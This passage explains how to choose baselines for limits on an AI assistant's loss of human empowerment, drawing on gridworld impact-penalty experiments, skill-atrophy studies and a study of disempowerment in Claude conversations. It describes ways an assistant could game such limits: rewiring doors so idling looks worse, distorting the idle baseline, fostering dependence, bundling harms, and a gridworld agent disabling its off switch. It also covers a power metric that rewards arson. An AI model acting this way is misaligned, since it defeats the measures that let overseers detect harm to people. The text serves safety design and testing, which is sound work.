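Suppose we now measure the owner's position again at each later round. If the wing has gone, the owner has lost its value for the whole remaining future, which is again worth 10. The expected loss after t rounds is therefore 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ). This is 1 after the first round, 6.5 after ten and 9.9 after fifty, and it approaches 10.

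The totals differ because the first account counts each round once and discounts it by its distance from the first day. Round 50 therefore has a weight of about 0.005, so losing the wing by then hardly matters. The second account measures from round 50 itself, giving that round full weight and then including the rounds after it.

Both figures are correct. The first helps someone decide whether to accept the assistant, and the second measures how much worse their position has become. Someone checking a limit during a long deployment needs the second figure, but they shouldn't add up readings from different rounds, because each one includes the full remaining value of the same lost wing.

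Both accounts keep the original position as the baseline. If a designer makes the present position the baseline, for example by resetting the starting state, the steered-world term vanishes. An owner who has already given up the wing could attain 0 on their own from that position, and no advice can take them below 0.

The lost guarantee can also be large when ε is small, if the horizon is long. Oberman proves that it is at most ε ÷ (1 − γ)² when each round is worth between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and a person follows the advice only one time in twenty (ε = 0.05), the bound is 5, which is half of the most they could attain.

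### When unaided skill fades

So far we have assumed that the person's own ability stays the same. Oberman acknowledges that it won't, since people lose skills they don't use, but leaves this atrophy out of the index. When the assistant is deployed, one can in principle observe what the person does without it. A few years later, that record will include skills the person has since lost.

Suppose eight of the sixteen rooms have old locks that take a knack to open. The assistant opens them for the owner every day for a year, and the owner loses the knack.

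| | At deployment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms the owner can use alone | 16 (4 bits) | 8 (3 bits) |
| Rooms the owner can use with the assistant | 16 (4 bits) | 16 (4 bits) |
| Loss of unaided empowerment since deployment | 0 | 1 bit |
| Apparent help from the assistant, compared with the owner alone at that time | 0 | 1 bit |

The last two rows describe the same change. With "alone at deployment" as the baseline, the owner has lost 1 bit of what they could do unaided. With "alone now" as the baseline, the assistant seems to provide 1 bit, although the owner has no more rooms than before it came. A limit that used the "alone now" baseline would also let the assistant shut any eight of the sixteen rooms, because the owner would still have the 3 bits they could now manage alone and the measured loss would be zero.

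The stepwise inaction baseline falls each day along with the owner's skill. A long rollout could register only a tiny loss from one day of missed practice. Under the initial inaction and no-deployment baselines, the owner goes on opening the locks and so keeps the skill, provided the model includes the effect of practice. A fixed record from the first day also preserves the skill, but using it would attribute the loss to the assistant even if the owner's hands had become too stiff for the locks anyway.

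The same choice of baselines arises in experiments with people. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 667 participants, 585 of them in the final analysis. Everyone solved three easy fraction problems alone, worked on eleven more, and then took a test of three problems without help. About half, chosen at random, could ask GPT-5 for help with the eleven. On the test, this group solved 71 per cent of the problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group.

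Most of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the test problems, 11 percentage points below their own score at the start, while the control group rose by 1 point. Their loss is 11 points measured against the starting state and 12 measured against people who never had the AI. The two baselines give similar results here, but only the control group shows how scores would have changed without the AI, through practice or because the test was harder than the first three problems. Liu and colleagues point out that people chose how to use the AI, so the result for this subgroup may not be causal.

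The whole session took about fifteen minutes, far less than years of use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this kind of evidence and warns that it doesn't establish lasting skill loss. In one experiment with high-school students, a tutor that guided them through the problems largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI caused. Another study found no later drop in skill.

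The review also covers a study of colonoscopies at several centres. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This is a starting-state comparison, so the drop may also reflect other changes over the same period.

Measuring "alone now" is also difficult. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do without it. A designer who infers unaided skill from assisted work will therefore miss some of the atrophy. To measure unaided skill, the designer needs people to work without the assistant occasionally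 and a record of how they do.

### Making the alternative worse

An assistant can reduce the measured loss by leaving the person with more empowerment or by making the baseline worse. In Lindner and colleagues' example of a fast-moving car, idling was already dangerous when the AI took over, but an assistant could also create such a danger itself.

Suppose that at step 1 the assistant rewires the house so that fifteen of the sixteen rooms lock whenever the assistant stops working. At step 2 it keeps working and locks eight rooms. Nothing else happens in this version, so the owner has 3 bits of empowerment left.

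| Baseline | Measured loss at step 1 | Measured loss at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Initial inaction | 0 | 1 |
| No-deployment | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, without rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 4 | 0 |

Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline registers none of the loss. The rewiring has no effect while the assistant works, and by step 2, only one room would be open even if the assistant did nothing instead of locking eight rooms.

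With rollouts, the rewiring is measured as a 4-bit loss at step 1. This is more than the owner has lost so far, but it is what the owner would lose if the assistant stopped, which seems reasonable to count. After the rewiring, the assistant can lock rooms without adding to the measured loss. A cap of 1 bit per action would prevent the rewiring, but a penalty might not if the task's reward were high enough.

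Atrophy has the same effect as the rewiring but stays under the cap. Each day that the owner doesn't practise on the old locks makes the idle course slightly worse, by far less than 1 bit.

The assistant can't change a baseline that branches off before its first action, such as the one where it has been idle since the start, but it can change the designer's estimate of that baseline. In the 2020 experiments on future tasks, the agent learned the effects of idling from the times it had idled. An assistant that idled only during floods would therefore make idling look far more harmful than it is.

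Oberman's index is also safe from the direct version, since its baseline stays fixed. If the assistant makes the person more dependent while its advice stays just as useful, what they can secure falls. The lost guarantee therefore rises, but the credit for help rises by the same amount, so the two cancel. A designer who tracked only the credit would reward the assistant for making people dependent.

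### A measure of power that rewards ruin

The author of the 2024 definition of corrigibility, the one with the one-minute freeze, later found a much worse fault of this kind in his own work. His AI was to maximise people's power, which he defined by a subtraction:

power = average value if the action comes from the person's values − average value if it comes from other, random values

The second term set a zero point, so that someone whose actions made no difference would have no power. He drew the values from a fixed distribution, so the AI had no reason to change what people actually wanted.

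He also had to account for an AI that could read people's values from their body language and ignore their requests. In the first term, he therefore had the AI see a person with one set of values take an action that fits another set, and he scored the result by that second set. This tests whether the AI would carry out a request even if it looked like a mistake. In the second term, the action fits the values the AI sees.

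The AI can exploit that difference by obeying when a person's request doesn't match their values and ruining everything when it does. The two always match in the second term, so that term becomes extremely low, and subtracting it makes the score high. But real people's requests usually match their values, so in practice the AI would ruin the world.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A person wants either the east wing or the west wing of a house, with equal probability. Getting the wing they want is worth 1, getting the other wing is worth 0, and a burnt house is worth −10.

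| What the AI does | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does what the person asks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Burns the house if the request matches the person's values, and otherwise obeys | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

The arsonist scores eleven times as high. The author now advises extreme care in subtracting any term that stands for what people value, even hypothetically. He thinks the obvious repair is to drop the second term, but worries that the AI would then serve typical goals whenever a request was unclear, and might gather power in the meantime. He would rather discard the formalism.

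A limit on lost empowerment also involves a subtraction, so it may have the same fault. To keep the loss small, the assistant needs the human's actual empowerment minus their empowerment under the baseline to be large. Subtracting the baseline in this way rewarded the assistant for rewiring the doors.

Here, however, the owner's empowerment in the actual house enters the measure with a plus sign. If the assistant burns the house down, the owner has 0 bits, and the loss is 4 bits under any baseline where the house is still standing with all its rooms open. In the corrigibility measure, by contrast, ruining people's actual situation raised the score.

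Counting only losses also helps, because once the baseline is low enough for the assistant to comply, lowering it further gives the assistant no advantage. If gains count too, this protection disappears. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, an assistant that rewired the doors and then left all sixteen rooms open would be credited with 4 bits at every step just for not stopping.

### Judging conversations without a counterfactual

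One way to avoid a shifting baseline is to define disempowerment without a baseline. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of people who use Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

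In the study's example, a person who wants to protect a forest has an AI draft a public comment, and the comment fails to express their position. This counts as disempowerment even though the person could still have written the comment themselves, because the study's definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities. Anthropic's own post about the study instead describes interactions that reduce people's ability to form accurate beliefs and act on their values, which is closer to measuring empowerment by what people can do.

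Applying this definition doesn't require modelling a world without the assistant, but determining what the assistant did still requires a comparison. Sharma and colleagues call an interaction disempowering if it moves someone further towards false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or misaligned actions, so identifying such an interaction requires knowing where the person was before it.

A transcript also seldom shows what someone's authentic values are, so the study mostly rates the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. An assistant at the bottom of the scale gives accurate information, helps users work out their own values and leaves decisions to them. This is in effect a reference policy, much like the neutral adviser for the owner who was thinking of letting rooms.

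Language models applied the scale to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent, and signs that a user had acted in ways that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

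Sharma and colleagues say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS is not disempowered. To them, a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. On an empowerment measure, the answer depends on whether the person can count on the GPS, which lets them reach all the same places but may leave them lost if it becomes unavailable.

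The study also treats dependence as a risk factor for disempowerment rather than a form of it. An assistant that only repeats people's decisions to them would therefore not disempower them, however much they came to rely on it.

Sharma and colleagues expect small distortions to compound, because people who act on false beliefs end up in situations shaped by those beliefs. But they examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't observe any compounding. In the 50-round example, each round would look much like the one before it. Users might not complain about the change either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

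## Choosing, combining and testing baselines

A designer who has to set a limit on lost empowerment can work through the choice in seven steps:

1. List the losses that the limit must catch, and whose losses they are.
2. List what would change without the assistant.
3. Check whether the assistant can safely do nothing.
4. Choose a main baseline.
5. Add a second limit for the losses that the first one misses.
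6. Set tolerances for single actions and for the total.
7. Test the assistant on cases where people agree on the right answer.

The first three steps come before any comparison of baselines because their answers often rule some of them out.

### What the limit must catch and what it must ignore

The list of losses should include who might lose empowerment, how quickly, and whether some options matter more than others. When people disagree about which effects are large, Naiff and Goel suggest conservatively treating an act as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. For empowerment, this means capping the largest individual loss instead of the average. If the assistant takes 2 bits of empowerment from a bystander and gives 2 to the owner, the average loss is zero but the largest is 2 bits. If a designer leaves someone off the list, the assistant can harm that person while the measured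 loss stays at zero.

Irreplaceable options need their own entry, because empowerment stays the same when one option is swapped for another. If one of the sixteen rooms is the only bathroom, a limit set in bits will still allow the assistant to replace access to it with access to a cupboard.

The baseline should include everything on the second list, which covers the weather, other people, the person's own plans and any help they would have found elsewhere. If it omits something, the assistant will tend to interfere, for example by hiding the tenant's email. The opposite mistake is to include a change that the assistant caused, such as a letting that followed a sales pitch. That mistake is harder to spot because the measured loss is zero. One warning sign is that people's habits drift toward whatever makes the assistant's job easier.

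To check whether idling is safe, the designer can stop the assistant at random moments in a simulation. If the car leaves the road or the savings get stuck between two banks, idling is the wrong baseline and the designer needs a substitute policy. An assistant trained with the idle baseline anyway will probably be reluctant to start jobs and careless in the middle of them. In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to replace inaction at each step, so that the comparison reflects what normally happens. This should be cheaper than hiring an expert to design a policy, but someone has to check that the simpler policy doesn't wedge doors too.

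### Choosing the main baseline

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes the world already suits them at deployment. The initial inaction baseline assumes the processes under way then will make it suit them. The stepwise baseline assumes people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. For an assistant that blocked a staircase two years ago, the third assumption is the most realistic, because the owner has since adjusted by building a study there.

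| Main baseline | Where it fits | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Short jobs where only the assistant changes anything | The assistant blocks the person's own decisions |
| Initial inaction | Jobs with delayed effects, as long as the simulated idle course stays believable | The assistant undoes finished work, or uses earlier help to excuse later harm |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Long deployments of an assistant that can stop safely at any moment | The assistant leaves its own wedges in place, or does harm in many small steps |
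| No deployment | Assistants that replace a person or an older system | The assistant takes on duties that nobody gave it |
| A careful substitute policy | Continuous control, such as driving | The assistant withholds useful help because the substitute would have done better |

Where both inaction baselines fit, delayed effects should probably decide the matter, because only the initial inaction baseline catches the ones that nobody foresaw.

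Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018 but the initial inaction baseline in 2020. Lindner and colleagues found both unsatisfactory and called for a new one.

### What the gridworld experiments compared

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines (starting state, initial inaction and stepwise inaction) with three measures of change: whether the agent could still reach the baseline state, how many states it could still reach, and how well it could still do on other goals. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without exploration, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 runs. They scored performance as 1 for the best behaviour and 0 for the fault under test, and the agent never saw this score.

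In the sushi test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, the second and third measures lowered the score to 0, so the penalty itself caused the interference. In the test with the vase on the conveyor belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and most penalties based on initial inaction lowered the score to 0.

With the starting-state baseline and the first measure, the agent passed by leaving the sushi alone, but the penalty had no influence on its behaviour. The agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

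Another test concerned irreversible changes. A box stood in the agent's way, and the shortest path pushed it permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path pushed it aside. The results were the same under all three baselines. With the second and third measures, the agent kept the box out of the corner. With the first it did not, because that measure gives every irreversible move the same maximum penalty, and the agent couldn't reach its goal without making one.

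Turner and colleagues ran five tests of attainable utility preservation in 2019, using 30 randomly generated goals and changing one design choice at a time. The planning agents looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their gridworld. To pass all five tests, an agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent with a stepwise baseline passed all five when it used rollouts and its penalty counted any change. It disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, or when the agent learned without a model and so had no rollouts.

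The table shows the results by baseline. For 2018 it covers the second and third measures only.

| Test | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (2018) and pallet (2019) | Interferes | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase on the belt (both years) | Keeps it safe | Puts it back, under most measures | Keeps it safe |
| Box or crate (both years) | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner |
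| Off switch (2018) | Leaves it working | Leaves it working only if any change counts | Not tested |
| Off switch (2019) | Disables it | Leaves it working if any change counts | Leaves it working if any change counts, with rollouts |

The two experiments gave different results for the off switch under the starting-state baseline, possibly because they weighted the penalty differently. Turner and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.67 and found that the agent with this baseline left the switch alone only at weights above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. Their 2018 results therefore show each baseline's best performance, but a designer outside a gridworld has no such score to tune against.

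The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues compared agents with and without a baseline, but the baseline was always initial inaction. Besides the sushi test, they included a vase in the agent's path, the box, and puzzles where the agent could get boxes stuck while collecting coins. An agent with no extra reward caused one side effect per episode in the vase and box tests, two in the puzzle with two boxes and three in the puzzle with three. A reward for being able to return to the starting state helped only with the vase. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so in the puzzles the agent lost that reward anyway and had no reason to avoid getting boxes stuck.

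An exact version of the reward for possible future tasks prevented every side effect in the vase, box and two-box tests, but ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural-network approximation still caused 0.12 side effects per episode with the vase, 0.22 with one box, 0.53 with two and 1.04 with three. These figures were the same with and without the baseline, so adding it reduced interference without increasing side effects, at least in these tests.

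The paper then recommends initial inaction over the stepwise baseline. This recommendation is based on an argument, the example of the open front door, rather than on an experiment, since none of the agents used a stepwise baseline.

All three papers measured what the agent could still reach or achieve, not a person's empowerment. Nobody appears to have published a test since then that varies the baseline for a person's empowerment. Yang and colleagues come closest, with simulated people in 400 layouts, but they varied the assistant's objective and used the same random reference throughout. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts if it inferred the user's goal, compared with 27 per cent if it maximised the user's empowerment.

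Whether the baseline matters as much is an open question, but testing it would take little computing time. Training takes about three minutes per layout and objective on a single graphics card, so even retraining all 800 assistants once would take about 40 hours. An experimenter could then score each one against a random, an idle and an absent assistant.

### Two limits in the same house

A stepwise cap lets small losses add up, and a cap based on initial inaction lets earlier help make up for later harm. The obvious remedy is to use both. Suppose no single action may cost the person more than half a bit compared with doing nothing, as judged by a rollout. Suppose also that the person may never have over half a bit less than if the assistant had been idle from the start. Only losses count. The table applies this pair to the house, with the fifty rounds of advice as a separate case. (The arithmetic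 follows from the earlier examples and doesn't come from any of the papers.)

| What the assistant does | Largest loss from one action | Largest loss against initial inaction | Stepwise cap | Cumulative cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the flood and does nothing else | 0 bits | 0 bits | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wedges the door and leaves it | 1 | 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Wedges the door, then removes the wedge | 1 | 0 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
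| Stops the flood, then jams half the rooms | 1 | 0 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Builds up reliance over fifty rounds of advice | 0.03 | 1.45 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Using both caps together catches the jam after the flood, which the cumulative cap misses, and the growing reliance, which the stepwise cap misses. But it also wrongly forbids the case of the removed wedge, in which an assistant props a door open to carry in a sofa and takes the wedge out before the door can jam.

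Changing the tolerances can't fix this. The removed wedge and the jam after the flood have the same two figures, 1 and 0, so any pair of caps that allows one also allows the other. The designer needs more information to tell them apart.

The assistant's plan could supply it. If rollouts follow that plan, as Lindner and colleagues would like, and the plan includes removing the wedge, the loss at step 1 is zero and the assistant may go ahead. As at the red light, it could then abandon the plan, but the cumulative cap prevents this because the jam would put the person 1 bit below the idle course. The jam after the flood still fails the stepwise cap.

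The repair still misses some losses. Once the assistant has stopped the flood, the person has 1 bit more empowerment than in the idle course. If the assistant then wedges a door, planning to remove the wedge, but fails to do so, the person ends up level with the idle course. Both caps allow this. A cap on any rise in the gap between the two courses would catch it, but would also penalize help that comes to an end.

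The two caps also fail to catch bundling, with or without the repair. Suppose the assistant, in a single action, installs a controller that holds back the flood at step 1 and jams half the rooms at step 3. If the rollout compares the two courses at step 3, the person has the same number of rooms either way, so neither cap registers a loss. A designer can guard against bundles by counting options separately, which at least protects the rooms that the flood would never have reached.

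The pair also forbids some favours, such as finding a tenant for an owner who would never have found one alone, or helping the owner rent out the rooms a step early. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask for feedback, which would work in both cases. The assistant could act freely when the penalty is below half a bit and ask the owner when it is above. The designer would then have to limit how the assistant asks, since it could use its questions to persuade the owner.

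### Setting the tolerances

A cap of half a bit is less strict than it sounds, because it allows the assistant to shut four of the sixteen rooms, a loss of about 0.42 bits. From twelve rooms, it could shut three more for the same loss. With a stepwise cap alone, six actions could take the person from sixteen rooms to twelve, nine, seven, five, four and then three. Shutting another room would then exceed half a bit. A cumulative cap of half a bit would stop the assistant at twelve.

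It therefore helps to work out what a tolerance means for the person's actual options before settling on it. A cap per action should be small enough to stop the least serious single loss on the designer's list. A cap on the total loss should reflect what the person would accept over the whole deployment, so the designer needs to state how long the deployment will last.

Enforcing a cap on total loss requires records that link one session to the next, and these may not exist. Sharma and colleagues, for example, could analyse only single conversations because of privacy restrictions. A designer without linked records can cap the loss within each session but will need another check on slow losses, such as occasional tests of what people can do unaided.

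A penalty needs a weight instead of a cap, and the useful range of weights can be narrow. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then pursue none of its other goals, so the scaled penalty for finishing was 1 multiplied by the weight λ:

net reward for reaching the goal = 1 − λ

At any λ above 1, the agent never finished. At low values, it began to push the crate into the corner.

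The usual advice is to start with a high weight and lower it until the assistant becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may jump from one at which the assistant does nothing to one at which it does harm. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice the harm, since the assistant may foresee long-term effects that people don't. They would rather overestimate impact than underestimate it, even though this makes the assistant less capable.

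*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the weight while the system is running. It builds on attainable utility preservation and uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that provide error guarantees from finite data. The guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which suits frequent, recoverable losses. But a low rate still allows an occasional permanent loss, such as a bricked-up doorway, so a hard cap still seems necessary for permanent losses.

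### Test cases and expected verdicts

Lindner and colleagues recommend testing each choice in a series of increasingly realistic environments. They compare this to testing a trading system on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. The gridworld results suggest two controls. The first is an assistant with no limit, because a bad baseline can create a fault that wasn't there before. The second is a check that the measured loss varies with what the assistant does, which would have shown that the pass in the sushi test was meaningless.

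It also helps to repeat the measurement with the person's actions divided up differently. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes actions. For example, a three-step measure will include the far wing of a house if crossing the house counts as one action, but not if it counts as five.

Each case below starts with sixteen open rooms, and nothing happens except what the row describes. The figures are the losses, in bits, that a correct implementation should output when it ignores gains. The stepwise figures are for the single worst action, with rollouts that end after all delayed effects have occurred.

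| Case | Should it count? | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood takes half the rooms | Only if the assistant was there to prevent it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 if a caretaker would have stopped it, otherwise 0 |
| The person decides alone to let half the rooms | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant talks them into it | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, unless the caretaker would have pressed them too |
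| The assistant wedges a door, which jams and shuts off half the rooms | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It removes the wedge in time | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It stops a flood that would have taken half the rooms, then jams half | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 if a caretaker would have stopped the flood, otherwise 0 |
| It builds up reliance over fifty rounds | Yes | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.03 | 1.45 |
| It takes over the person's pump and locks fifteen rooms | Yes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

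If an implementation gives a different figure, the cause is probably something other than the baseline, such as a rollout that stops too early or a model that holds the person's behaviour fixed. The no-deployment column looks best only because the table assumes what the caretaker would have done, which a designer would have to guess.

Anyone who publishes a figure for lost empowerment should give it under at least two baselines and say what the idle action or substitute policy was. Comparing the figures helps to identify what caused the loss. If a loss appears only against the starting state, nature or the person's own decisions usually caused it. If it appears against a world without the assistant but not against one where the assistant is idle, the assistant has probably displaced some other help or taken over something that was dangerous to leave alone. If it appears only in the stepwise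 figures, the assistant later repaired it or had already made up for it. In the original house, with its flood, tenant and jammed door, "3 bits" and "1 bit" are both correct, but a reader who saw only one of them couldn't tell how much of the loss the assistant caused.
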